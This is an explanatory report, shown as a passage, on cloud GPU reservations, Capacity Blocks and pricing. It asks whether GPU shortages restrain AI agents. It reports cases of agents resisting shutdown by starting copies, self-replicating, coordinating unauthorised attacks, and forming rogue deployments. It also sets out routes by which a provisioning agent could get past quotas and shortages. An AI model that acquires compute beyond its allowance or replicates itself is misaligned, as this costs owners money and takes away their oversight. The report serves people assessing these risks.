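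Machines that are already running can fill an open reservation too. If the company had four matching machines running when it made the reservation, those four would take all the places, leaving nothing in reserve. Machines that AWS services start on a customer's behalf can also fill the reservation. These services include AWS Batch, which runs queued jobs, and EC2 Auto Scaling, which adds servers as demand rises.

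The launch request also has a setting that controls whether a machine uses a reservation. The value "open" lets the machine use a matching open reservation if there is room and otherwise starts it as an ordinary on-demand machine, according to AWS's *CapacityReservationSpecification*. The value "none" keeps the machine out of any reservation, even one with free places. The value "capacity-reservations-only" prevents the launch from falling back to on-demand machines. A company could use that last value to keep a provisioning agent within a reservation, but an agent that writes its own launch requests could choose another value.

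Azure reservations belong to a group, and a machine uses one only if its settings name that group, so Azure has no equivalent of the open reservation. The owner can share a group with up to 100 other Azure subscriptions, according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature, but must first give their users permission to read it and deploy machines into it. Google's reservations, like AWS's, accept any matching machine unless the customer restricts them to machines that name the reservation.

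### Capacity Blocks

AWS customers who want H100s or newer GPUs for a known period can buy a Capacity Block, a group of machines booked for fixed dates. AWS first sold its B200 machines only as Capacity Blocks, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Even a customer with a large P-family quota could not get a B200 any other way at launch.

AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* describes how customers buy a block. The customer specifies the instance type, number of machines, duration, earliest start and latest end. AWS offers a start time, zone and price, choosing the cheapest option if several dates fit. Blocks can be booked from 30 minutes to eight weeks ahead, and last 1 to 14 days or a multiple of seven days up to 182.

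Customers who book ahead may still find no GPU block of the right size on the dates they need, but they find out weeks before the job starts, in time to change the plan.

One block can contain up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s if they are p5.48xlarge machines. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, an organisation can have up to 256 machines across all its accounts on any one date, or 2,048 H100s, and blocks of 64 aren't available for every machine type in every region. AWS places the machines in a block close together on a fast network, so a large training job can use them as one cluster.

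AWS charges the full price of a Capacity Block up front. According to *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, AWS bills the account between five minutes and twelve hours after the purchase and releases the block if the payment fails. Once the payment goes through, the customer can't cancel, move or split the block. Savings Plans don't reduce its price.

A launch request must name the block's reservation ID to use it, so an unrelated launch can't fill the block by accident. Other accounts in the same company can also use the block. AWS announced this sharing in February in *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026), as a way to keep paid-for GPUs busy. Accounts can't share blocks of UltraServers, which are groups of machines joined by especially fast links, such as the one with 72 B200s that AWS rents by the block in Dallas.

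Blocks end at 11:30 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but AWS starts shutting down the machines at 11:00 to prepare them for the next customer. It sends a notice ten minutes before the shutdown starts. A training job in a block must save its progress before its machine shuts down, or the customer loses any work done since the last save. When an immediate reservation ends, any machines in it keep running.

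### The price of four machines for a week

Suppose the account with a P-family quota of 768 vCPUs buys a Capacity Block of four p5.48xlarge machines in Ohio for seven days. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists each machine at $41.528 an hour from July 2026, or $5.191 per H100.

4 machines × 168 hours = 672 machine-hours

672 machine-hours × $41.528 = $27,906.82

AWS charges this amount when the customer books. Standard Linux costs nothing extra, but Red Hat's version would add $1.8432 an hour for each running machine. Because AWS starts shutting the machines down half an hour early, the customer gets at most 670 of the 672 machine-hours and pays about $83 for the two it can't use.

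The same 672 hours would cost about $36,990 on demand at the price AWS set in June 2025, so the block is roughly a quarter cheaper if the customer uses all of it. But an on-demand customer can stop paying when the job is done, so the block is cheaper only if the job keeps all four machines for more than about 127 of the 168 hours. A job that finished in 100 hours would cost about $22,000 on demand, nearly $6,000 less than the block. A customer who buys the block for a job that short pays the difference to be certain of having the machines.

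That certainty used to cost less. In an AWS example from March 2025, a customer in Ohio books four p5.48xlarge machines for 48 hours at $31.464 per machine per hour, or $6,041 before operating-system charges. At the July 2026 rate, the same booking costs $7,973, or 32 per cent more. AWS also cut the on-demand price over that period, so the block rate rose from about a third of the on-demand rate to about three-quarters. At the March 2025 rates, a customer could leave a block idle more than half the time and still pay less than on-demand.

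### Price rises in 2026

AWS periodically adjusts block prices according to supply and demand, so they follow the shortage more closely than its on-demand prices do. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that in January 2026 the hourly rate for a p5e.48xlarge, which has eight H200s, rose from $34.61 to $39.80 in most regions. InfoQ (2026) noted that AWS planned to review prices again in April. The year's second increase, of about 20 per cent, came on 1 July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026).

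The two rises together took the p5e to $47.76, 38 per cent above its price at the start of the year. The p5en.48xlarge, which has the same GPUs and faster networking, cost $54.92 in American regions in July, 32 per cent above the January figure that ITPro gave for most regions. In Northern California, the p5e had cost $49.75 after the January rise, but it became slightly cheaper in July, when AWS charged the same rate for it everywhere.

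AWS scheduled another price update for October 2026, so a block bought after that may cost more or less than in the example. An update doesn't affect blocks already bought, even if those blocks start later. Customers who expect prices to rise therefore have a reason to book early, but doing so is riskier because they can't cancel.

Other sellers may ask for much longer commitments. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Aran Khanna, who runs Archera, as saying that access to a B300, one of Nvidia's newest GPUs, takes a two-year commitment with 25 to 30 per cent paid up front. The article links his remark to smaller clouds that specialise in GPUs. Khanna has an interest here, because Archera sells insurance against unused commitments. By contrast, AWS lists eight-GPU B300 machines in Capacity Blocks at $112.32 an hour, so a customer could rent one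 for a day for about $2,700 if AWS had a block available.

### AWS future-dated reservations

AWS also lets customers request an ordinary reservation that starts 5 to 120 days later. This option covers the G family, which has smaller GPUs such as the L4, A10G and L40S, but not the P family. Customers can use it to secure GPUs for running a finished model, but they need a Capacity Block or an immediate reservation for H100s.

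AWS assesses each request, usually within five days, and may refuse it. It considers the expected supply, the size of the request, the length of the commitment and how far ahead the customer asks. It recommends asking at least eight weeks ahead. The request must cover at least 32 vCPUs, and the minimum commitment for most instance types is 14 days. AWS sometimes holds the customer to a shorter commitment than the customer offered.

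The customer starts paying when the machines become available, but the reservation counts against on-demand quota as soon as AWS starts to assess the request. A customer who asks in January for machines in April needs enough spare quota in January, and can't use that quota for anything else in the meantime.

The reservation is targeted when it starts. According to AWS, this makes the new machines add to those the customer already runs, which could otherwise fill the reservation immediately. The customer can later change the reservation to open.

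Since June 2026, customers have also been able to cancel future-dated Capacity Reservations, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026). AWS may charge for this, depending on the timing, but it first shows the customer a quote and cancels only if the customer accepts. For a reservation already within its commitment, the quote includes the number of hours for which charges will continue and the date they stop, according to AWS's *CancellationTerms*. Customers can't cancel Capacity Blocks.

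### SageMaker training plans

SageMaker is AWS's managed service for building and training AI models. Its customers can book GPUs through a training plan, which reserves machines for SageMaker training jobs or for clusters that SageMaker manages. As with a Capacity Block, the customer chooses the type, number and dates, pays in full upfront and can't cancel.

SageMaker has its own quotas, which apply to one instance type at a time, not to a whole family. Jamison lists separate quota codes for training plans with H100 and A100 machines, and others for ordinary SageMaker training jobs. A company that reduces its EC2 quota for P machines therefore does not change how many H100s it can book through SageMaker.

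### Google's booked and queued GPUs

Google sells scheduled capacity in several forms. In a standard future reservation, the customer requests machines from a certain date. If Google approves the request after reviewing it, it creates the reservation on that date and starts charging. The customer can withdraw until a deadline called the lock time, but must take the machines after that.

Calendar mode is closer to a Capacity Block. It is meant for shorter projects, with bookings of up to 90 days, and customers can see which dates have capacity before they submit a request. Once Google approves the booking, customers must pay for the whole period even if they don't use it. The machines don't count against the customer's GPU quota, so customers can book H200s and newer GPUs this way even though they can't start them on demand.

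With Flex-start, the customer requests a number of machines and the request waits in a queue with no set start date. When Google can supply the full number, it starts them all together. They can run for up to seven days, and the customer can stop them sooner. The customer pays only once they start, so a job that needs every machine doesn't run up charges for machines that sit idle waiting for the rest, as it can in a managed instance group. The customer also doesn't need a script that retries the request every ten minutes.

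A flex-start customer still has to wait for GPUs during a shortage. The request uses preemptible quota, although Google doesn't take the machines back at short notice as it does with spot machines. If an owner sets a low standard quota for a provisioning agent but leaves the preemptible quota high, the agent can therefore still request GPUs through flex-start.

### Azure's blocks

Microsoft has added scheduled reservations to Azure, with time limits that closely resemble AWS's. The *ScheduleProfile interface* describes a "block" reservation that lasts 1 to 14 days or 3 to 26 weeks and starts within 56 days. The maximum length of 26 weeks (182 days) and the maximum lead time of 56 days (eight weeks) both match those of an AWS Capacity Block. A customer who wants a block to start the same day has to request it before 11:30 a.m. UTC, which is also when AWS's blocks end.

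The customer can't change the block's start or end time after creating it, even if the project is delayed. Microsoft's sample code books one H100 machine from noon on 1 August 2025 until 11:30 the next morning. Azure's H100s can therefore be booked this way, although they aren't on the Chinese list of immediate reservations.

### What limits a customer with a reservation

A reservation changes the number of free machines in the earlier formula for machines granted. For the reservation's holder, it equals the number of unused places in the reservation, which other customers can't take.

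The account with 768 vCPUs of P quota has enough for four p5.48xlarge machines, but if the zone has none free, it can get only the machines it has already reserved. If it reserved two, it gets two. That reservation uses half the quota, and the other half doesn't help while the zone has no free machines. If it reserved four, it gets four and has no quota left, so a fifth would require both a larger quota and a free machine.

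A hardware shortage no longer limits what this account can start within its reservation. The owner may have watched an AI agent struggle for months to get more than one machine and concluded that it couldn't grow. Once a colleague reserves four machines for another project and leaves the reservation open, the agent's next launches can succeed without any change to the agent, its permissions or its quota. If the reservation is targeted instead, an agent with permission to list the account's reservations can still look up the ID and specify it at launch.

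A reservation benefits its holder but leaves less capacity in the zone for customers without one, because they can't use reserved machines even when those machines are idle. The long contracts that tie up much of AWS's capacity have the same effect on a far larger scale.

### GPUs outside the on-demand quota

Capacity Blocks break the link between the ordinary quota and the number of GPUs an account can run. If the account with 768 vCPUs holds a block of four machines, the most it can run is:

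machines running = 4 + min(4, machines free)

The first four machines come from the block and use none of the quota. The rest are on-demand machines, which the quota still limits to four. The account can therefore run four machines in a zone with no free machines and eight in a zone with ten free. Those eight machines have 64 H100s, twice the number that the on-demand quota alone allows.

Cutting the on-demand quota to zero would remove only the second term. The account could still run the four machines in the block and buy another block, so a P-family quota of zero doesn't mean that the account can't run H100s.

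Jamison lists separate Capacity Block quotas for accounts and organisations, and for H100 machines and the two kinds of H200 machine, though all three machine types share a single on-demand quota. To find the most GPUs an account could run, its owner has to add up the on-demand, spot, Capacity Block and SageMaker quotas in every region.

A provisioning agent that can only start on-demand machines is capped by its quota, and a shortage may hold it well below that cap. If it can also buy capacity blocks, it can get past both limits. After an insufficient-capacity error, it could search for a block starting in 30 minutes, pay for it and launch into it. This is a legitimate use of the product, which AWS sells to customers who can't get machines on demand. An agent told to finish a training job by Friday might reasonably see buying a block as the obvious next step.

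### Money that can't be recovered

The cost of starting on-demand machines by mistake grows by the hour until the owner shuts them down. If an agent mistakenly starts four p5.48xlarge machines and the owner shuts them down after three hours, the loss is about $660. If the agent instead buys the week-long block of four such machines from the earlier example, the loss is $27,907, about 42 times as much, however quickly the owner notices.

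The largest possible purchase, a block of 64 p5.48xlarge machines for 182 days, comes to 279,552 machine-hours, or about $11.6 million at the July rate. It would require a large enough block quota, an offer of that size from AWS and a successful payment, and few accounts would meet all three conditions. It would not depend on the on-demand quota or the number of machines free at the time.

AWS doesn't allow cancellation even while a block is "payment-pending", the state between purchase and payment. The block lapses if the payment fails, but the delay doesn't help a company whose payments normally succeed. Afterwards, the owner can try to get some value from the block by sharing it with other accounts in the company. Archera sells insurance that pays customers the difference on commitments they leave unused, but the customer has to arrange it as part of the commitment. It is more practical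 to prevent the purchase by withholding permission to buy.

The risk with immediate reservations is instead that the owner forgets one and it keeps accruing charges. The owner can cancel at any time, so no single purchase commits them to a large bill. But four reserved p5.48xlarge machines would cost about $158,500 over 30 days even if none were switched on, and an owner who checks on an agent by counting its running machines wouldn't see them. AWS advises setting up an automatic alert for when usage stays below half of the reserved capacity for more than 24 hours. Four idle machines would cost about $5,280 on the first day, before the alert arrived.

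## Whether scarcity works as a safeguard

An owner who has watched an agent fail for months to get more than one GPU machine may conclude that the shortage makes the agent safe, however large the account's quota. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The harm the owner fears requires scarce GPUs.
2. The agent can't use GPUs that someone else already holds.
3. A request that fails stays failed.
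4. The shortage will last as long as the agent keeps running.

If all four premises are true, the agent can't do the harm. An owner who gives each premise an independent 80 per cent chance of being true should give all four together only a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). If any premise is false, the harm may still never happen, perhaps because the agent never attempts it, but the owner can't credit the shortage for that.

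### Harm that needs no scarce GPUs

The case for relying on scarcity is strongest when the feared harm involves the largest AI models. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes. The GPUs in a p5.48xlarge have 640 GB of memory in total, so one copy of such a model needs at least four of these machines. In practice it needs more, because the GPUs also need memory for computation. An agent that tried to run its own copy would have to find many recent, linked GPUs, which are the hardest kind to get.

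Unauthorised AI research could also need a lot of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has argued that if models learn to improve themselves fully, the pace of progress will depend almost entirely on available computing power. In that case, an agent with few GPUs would progress slowly, however capable it was.

But not all research needs that much. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, each with eight H200s for up to eight days. It notes that Anthropic's test of automated AI research uses only CPUs and that OpenAI's uses a single H100 for less than a day. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, scientists in each field advised on what hardware to give the agents. The agents had eight H200s for six of the 15 problems and an ordinary server with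 32 vCPUs for the other nine.

Smaller models need far less hardware than the largest ones. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one A100, which they price at $1 to $2 an hour.

An agent can also use GPUs without renting them, by calling a hosted model. The model runs on its provider's hardware, so the customer needs only an account and an ordinary server to send requests from. Many agents already work this way. An agent with a large enough budget could start a hundred helpers even during a severe GPU shortage, because the provider has already secured the GPUs.

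| What the agent does | Hardware it needs | Effect of a GPU shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or leaks company data | The machine it already runs on | None |
| Runs a hundred helpers on a hosted model | Ordinary servers | Little, unless the model's host also runs short |
| Runs its own copy of a 27-billion-parameter model | One A100 | A delay |
| Runs its own copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model | At least four linked machines with eight H100s each | A long delay, perhaps a complete block |
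| Trains a leading model | Thousands of linked GPUs | Nearly a complete block for anyone without a contract |

Scarcity does have the advantage of pushing agents towards hosted models, whose providers can see the requests and close the account. Nobody outside can see the requests to a model that an agent runs on its own GPUs. But this advantage depends on the provider noticing the misuse, and it doesn't help with the harm in the first row of the table, which is probably the one that most companies should worry about first.

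### GPUs that someone else holds

If an agent works for a customer without a reservation or a long contract and can only rent machines on demand, it cannot use the GPUs that other companies hold, even idle ones.

A GPU shortage may not stop an agent from using GPUs that its own company already holds. The agent's launches can fill an open reservation that someone else at the company made for another project. The agent may also have permission to run jobs on machines that employees have already started, in which case neither the account's quota nor the zone's free capacity limits it. ClearML's survey suggested that many companies have GPUs to spare.

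Companies that develop AI are the extreme case, because they hold huge numbers of GPUs and run many agents on them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. A shortage of GPUs for rent would hardly affect such a deployment, since it could run on hardware the company already has.

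*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a case in which agents at OpenAI created a message board on the company's internal infrastructure and used it to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations.

Scarcity gives busy GPUs some protection. If an agent takes eight GPUs from a 64-GPU training job, the job slows down or stops. During a shortage, the owner can't simply replace the missing GPUs, so they have good reason to find out what happened. Idle GPUs have less protection, because an agent can use them overnight without disrupting anyone's work.

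### Agents that keep trying

A customer who is refused an ordinary on-demand machine has to request it again. Many scripts give up after a few attempts, and an agent with a deadline might abandon the plan or finish the job with fewer machines.

A patient agent is much more likely to get a GPU, because it can keep asking until the shortage ends. It can also try other regions, accept a different GPU model or join Google's queue. Providers recommend most of these steps to their customers, so an agent could take them without malicious intent.

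The closest evidence on how agents react to losing resources comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of mostly older language models on a Kubernetes cluster. Each agent was told to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to free up resources. Fourteen of the 21 started at least one more copy in half or more of their runs. The task required moving the service out of the process's reach, which only seven ever did.

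Some agents were persistent but ineffective. One version of Alibaba's Qwen requested nine copies, then requested nine again after the number fell. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to run more than three copies in 80 per cent of its runs but completed the task in only 20 per cent. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the problem but did not detect that it had, and created another set of copies.

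Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which limits on resources made some models less likely to copy themselves. A threat of shutdown could make them try again, even when their instructions prohibited it.

These results suggest that scarcity discourages some agents and makes others ask for more. But the results come from a cluster that started the copies and then removed them, whereas a cloud provider with no free GPUs never starts the machines. Newer models may also behave differently.

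An agent that places extra orders during a shortage can end up with more machines than it needs when the shortage ends. Suppose an agent needs four p5.48xlarge machines and, to improve its chances, leaves open orders for four in each of five regions. If all five regions get new capacity overnight and the quotas allow it, the agent gets 20 machines. At about $55 an hour each, they cost about $1,100 an hour, or $26,400 a day.

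Persistence is less useful to an agent that needs many linked GPUs. It can collect machines one at a time in a single zone, but it has to pay for the machines it has while it waits for the rest, and the owner may notice them sitting idle. Scarcity therefore restrains large projects more than small ones. A budget cap strengthens that restraint by limiting how long the agent can hold an incomplete set.

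### When the shortage ends

AWS has already sold most of its big blocks of capacity for 2027, so an owner might reasonably plan on the general GPU shortage continuing next year.

An agent can still launch machines during a general shortage if one of the places where it has quota has enough free for as long as the launch takes. Some zones in the spot traces from 2026 were full during the day but had H100s available at night. Capacity might also open up when a large customer releases its machines or the provider opens a new data hall, and neither has any reason to tell the owners of other accounts.

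Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that enough machines become free for an agent to launch everything its quota allows. The chance that this happens at least once is about 3 per cent over three days and 63 per cent over 100 days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Relying on the shortage is therefore much safer for a short project than for an agent that runs all year, even though the daily chance is the same.

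Better models also weaken the restraint, because they do more with the same hardware. Air and colleagues tested whether two generations of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, each running on a single A100, could copy themselves to another computer. The older model failed in all 25 runs in which it attempted the task, while the newer one succeeded in 4 of 31. An owner who decides that an agent can do little harm with one GPU might need to revise that judgement a year later, even if the agent's hardware has not changed.

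### Research on AI systems that acquire compute

Researchers have studied whether AI systems could obtain their own computing power, or compute, mainly because of concern about autonomous replication, where a model sets up working copies of itself without human control. In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed in 2025 with RepliBench, which separately tests the abilities that replication would require, such as obtaining money and compute, setting up a model on a new machine, and keeping it there. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

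Models improved quickly on these tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a selection of 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were best at obtaining compute and money, and weaker at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. This matters for the argument from scarcity because a GPU shortage makes it harder to obtain compute, which is part of what the models did best. But the tasks were simplified, and a model that can buy compute in a test may still be unable to buy it from a real provider that has none available.

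Air and colleagues went further in May 2026 by testing the whole process, including breaking into the computer that would host the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own parameters. In another test, the small Qwen model spread through a chain of machines in four countries, making three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

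The researchers always provided a target that had suitable GPUs and was easy to break into. They acknowledge that few servers on the internet have such GPUs, and think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world. This supports the idea that scarce hardware restrains AI systems. But this scarcity differs from a cloud shortage, because nobody can rent a server that is busy with its owner's work, while an intruder might still be able to use it.

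In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, questioned whether AI models need data-centre GPUs to replicate. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), reports that a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also got a 26-billion-parameter model to run, though slowly, by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 altogether.

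Nolan reports that when Zhou and Freeman tested the whole process on a simulated network of eight devices, a larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. The small models could do many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same rate. They think such a system would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days.

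Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. That is a good reason to doubt that such a system could spread through well-protected devices. It is less relevant to hardware limits, because the TV boxes did run the model. If small models become capable enough, a shortage of H100s would barely slow this kind of replication.

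Crawley and Tanaka offer a mathematical way to think about what scarcity does to a group of agents that tries to grow. Suppose there are N agents. In each round they make a joint attempt to add more, which succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, they add κ new agents for each existing one. They also lose a fraction μ of their number in every round, for example because someone detects them or their money runs out. The expected change in one round is:

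change in number of agents = N × (κ × p − μ)

The group grows if p is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if p is smaller. In the model, p rises with N because larger groups can accomplish more, so a group may need to reach a certain size before it can grow by itself.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that compute doesn't run short, and say that κ would otherwise have to vary with the size of the group. Suppose the group loses 10 per cent of its agents in each round. If κ is 0.5, the group grows when p is above 20 per cent. If a shortage cuts κ to 0.25, p has to be above 40 per cent. If κ falls below 0.1, the group shrinks even if every attempt succeeds, so a severe enough shortage works as a safeguard in this model.

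The protection lasts only as long as the shortage. A group with a p of 30 per cent would shrink by 2.5 per cent a round while κ was 0.25. If new GPUs brought κ back to 0.5, the same group would grow by 5 per cent a round without becoming any more capable. These numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy model that isn't meant to make precise predictions.

None of these studies tested how an agent behaves when a cloud provider keeps returning insufficient-capacity errors. The experiments supplied the hardware or simulated the purchase, and the theory assumes enough hardware is available. Claims that a shortage would stop a capable agent, or that the agent would easily get around it, therefore rest on indirect evidence.

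### The compute-governance view

Compute governance is the idea that governments can influence what people do with AI by controlling access to the chips it runs on. Its supporters point out that AI chips are countable physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the leading GPUs, TSMC makes their processors, and three companies make most of the memory. Someone who wanted to train a dangerous model would need to get thousands of these chips from a few sellers, any of which could refuse.

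As Nolan notes, large models are also easier for their developers to monitor and shut down, because they have to run in data centres.

The argument that scarcity works as a safeguard is strongest for projects that need thousands of GPUs at once. When GPUs are scarce, a buyer of that size has to sign a long contract, often years in advance, and so has to deal with people who can ask what the GPUs are for. A provisioning agent would find it very hard to arrange such a contract without its company knowing.

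Scarcity becomes a weaker safeguard as costs fall. AISI observes that the cost of developing a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so many others will later be able to afford an ability that only a few companies can afford today. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders can see a dangerous ability coming and when malicious people can readily use it. AISI is writing about safeguards on the most capable models, but expensive hardware can also provide such a buffer, which is useful only if people use the time to prepare.

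Keeping chips away from outsiders also doesn't restrain agents that already have access to plenty of chips, such as agents inside AI companies and large cloud customers.

Much of the benefit that supporters describe comes from the concentration of chips rather than their scarcity. A few large companies that kept most chips in their data centres could still check their customers and cut off the dangerous ones if chips became plentiful, but nobody could supervise thousands of small owners, even if chips remained scarce. So someone can accept the case for compute governance and still think it unwise to rely on a shortage to restrain an agent in a particular account.

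### Scarcity and deliberate limits

A deliberate limit is one that someone sets to restrain an account or an agent, such as a quota, a budget cap or a withheld permission.

| Question | GPU scarcity | Deliberate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | Nobody; it results from supply and other customers' demand | The account's owner, sometimes through the provider |
| Does the owner know it beforehand? | No | Yes |
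| Can it apply to one agent? | No; it affects every customer who wants the same machines | Yes, if the agent has its own account or credentials |
| Can the owner test it? | Only for the moment of the test | Yes, and the result holds until someone changes the limit |

Nobody sets the level of scarcity, so nobody is responsible for maintaining it. AWS spends hundreds of billions of dollars trying to add capacity as fast as it can, and its customers would complain if it didn't. An owner who relies on the shortage as a safeguard is therefore relying on AWS to keep falling short of demand.

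The owner also can't choose the limit that scarcity imposes. Suppose a company's agent needs up to two GPU machines and should never have more than four. A quota can cap it at exactly four. The zone's free capacity, however, might be zero machines on Monday, when the agent has work to do, and thirty on Thursday, when a fault makes it order everything it can. Scarcity blocks useful and harmful requests alike, and it affects the owner's other projects too. It can also make the owner reluctant to shut down a misbehaving agent's machines, because they might be hard to get back.

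Providers apply quotas to whole accounts, so an agent that shares an account with ten engineers also shares their quota. A company that wants a separate quota for the agent has to give it its own account.

Scarcity does have one advantage over most deliberate limits, because nobody can waive it. That makes it the kind of hard constraint that *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends. A manager in a hurry or the provider's automated system can approve a larger quota, and an agent with the right permission can request one, but none of them can add H100s to a full zone. However, an agent with permission to buy a Capacity Block may be able to get GPUs despite the shortage, so the constraint is hard only for agents that can't buy one.

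Deliberate limits can also be badly chosen or out of date, and a limit that nobody checks could be no better than the shortage. But the owner can check a deliberate limit, unlike a shortage.

### The masking problem

A shortage can make an unsafe quota look safe. Suppose an agent has enough quota for 100 large GPU machines, although its work never requires more than two. Whenever it asks for more, the zone has none available. After six months the bills are small and nothing has gone wrong, so the owner concludes that the quota is harmless without ever having seen what the agent does when it can get 100 machines.

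A simple calculation shows roughly how little the owner has learned. Suppose the owner starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the agent has a fault, and that a faulty agent has a 5 per cent chance of ordering far too many machines on any day when they are available. If machines had been available on all 180 days, a faulty agent would have had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding an incident (0.95¹⁸⁰), so the clean record would be excellent evidence that the agent had no such fault.

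If machines were available on only two of the 180 days, a faulty agent would have had about a 90 per cent chance (0.95²) of avoiding an incident. The owner's suspicion that the agent is faulty should therefore fall only from 10 per cent to about 9. If machines were never available, it should not fall at all, because a faulty agent and a sound one would have produced the same bills.

The shortage also hides faults in the other safeguards. A spending alert that has never gone off may be broken, or may send its messages to someone who has left the company. The engineer assigned to respond to a sudden jump in the number of machines has never had to do it. The owner would discover these problems all at once when capacity returned and the agent's orders went through.

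During a shortage, an owner who mistakes a capacity error for a quota problem may ask for a higher quota. Raising the quota from 768 to 1,920 vCPUs increases the most the agent can spend on p5.48xlarge machines from about $220 to $550 an hour once capacity returns, though the change appears harmless during the shortage.

Testing the quota during a shortage may also fail to show whether it works. The owner would request one machine more than the quota allows and look for a quota error. If the zone is full, the provider may return a capacity error instead, since the guides don't specify which check comes first for on-demand launches. The owner still wouldn't know whether the quota would have stopped the request.

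AI developers have made a similar mistake with a different restraint. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulated environment without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The mistake is harder to notice when an owner relies on a GPU shortage because, unlike the supposed lack of internet access, the shortage is real. Every check made while it lasts seems to confirm that the agent can't grow.

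Failed requests can expose some faults that don't appear on the bill. If the account's logs show that an agent with work for two machines requested 50 and got a capacity error, the owner can learn about the fault without paying for the extra machines. But the owner has to check the failed requests to find this out, and has little reason to do so if they believe the shortage has solved the problem.

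## Shutdown and recovery when GPUs are hard to replace

A customer who switches off a cloud machine can normally start it again a few minutes later. During a GPU shortage, the provider may rent the hardware to someone else in the meantime, and the restart then fails with an insufficient-capacity error. Whether this can happen depends on how the customer switches the machine off.

### Reboot, stop and delete

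A reboot restarts the operating system on the same physical server. Stopping a machine shuts it down but keeps its disks and settings, so the customer can start it again. Deleting a machine, which AWS calls terminating it, is permanent.

| Action | AWS | Microsoft (Azure) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot or reset | Keeps the GPU | Keeps the GPU | Keeps the GPU |
| Stop | Gives it up | "Stopped" keeps it; "deallocated" gives it up | Gives it up |
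| Hibernate or suspend | Gives it up | Gives it up | Not possible with a GPU |
| Delete | Gives it up | Gives it up | Gives it up |

According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, a stopped machine usually moves to a different server when it starts again. On Google Cloud, GPUs don't stay attached to a stopped machine, according to *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*. Google labels a stopped machine TERMINATED, the word AWS uses for one that no longer exists.

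According to Microsoft, a "stopped" Azure machine keeps its place on a server at the normal price, while a "deallocated" machine releases the hardware, and the customer pays only for its disks and network. The Stop button in Azure's web portal deallocates the machine, but a shutdown command inside the machine only stops it. On AWS, the same command stops the machine and releases its hardware by default, so an agent that shuts down its own machine loses the GPU there but keeps it on Azure.

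On all three clouds, customers can usually tell from the bill whether they still have the GPU. If they have stopped paying for it, they no longer have it. Smaller providers can work the same way. IONOS's *Features and Benefits* warns that stopping a GPU machine returns the GPU to a shared pool and the machine may later fail to start.

People sometimes say "reboot" when they mean stop and start. The IT company Connection investigated a weekly "reboot" script on Azure that stopped a customer's servers and started them again. One week, Azure had no room for the database server when the script tried to start it. A true reboot would have kept the server's place. These were ordinary servers, but the same script would be riskier with GPUs.

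Customers can't avoid every stop. Google stops GPU machines for maintenance on the underlying server, and Google Cloud gives one hour's notice.

### Machines that would not restart

Several customers reported in 2025 and 2026 that they had stopped a GPU machine and couldn't restart it. These are individual reports, so they show that this happens but not how often.

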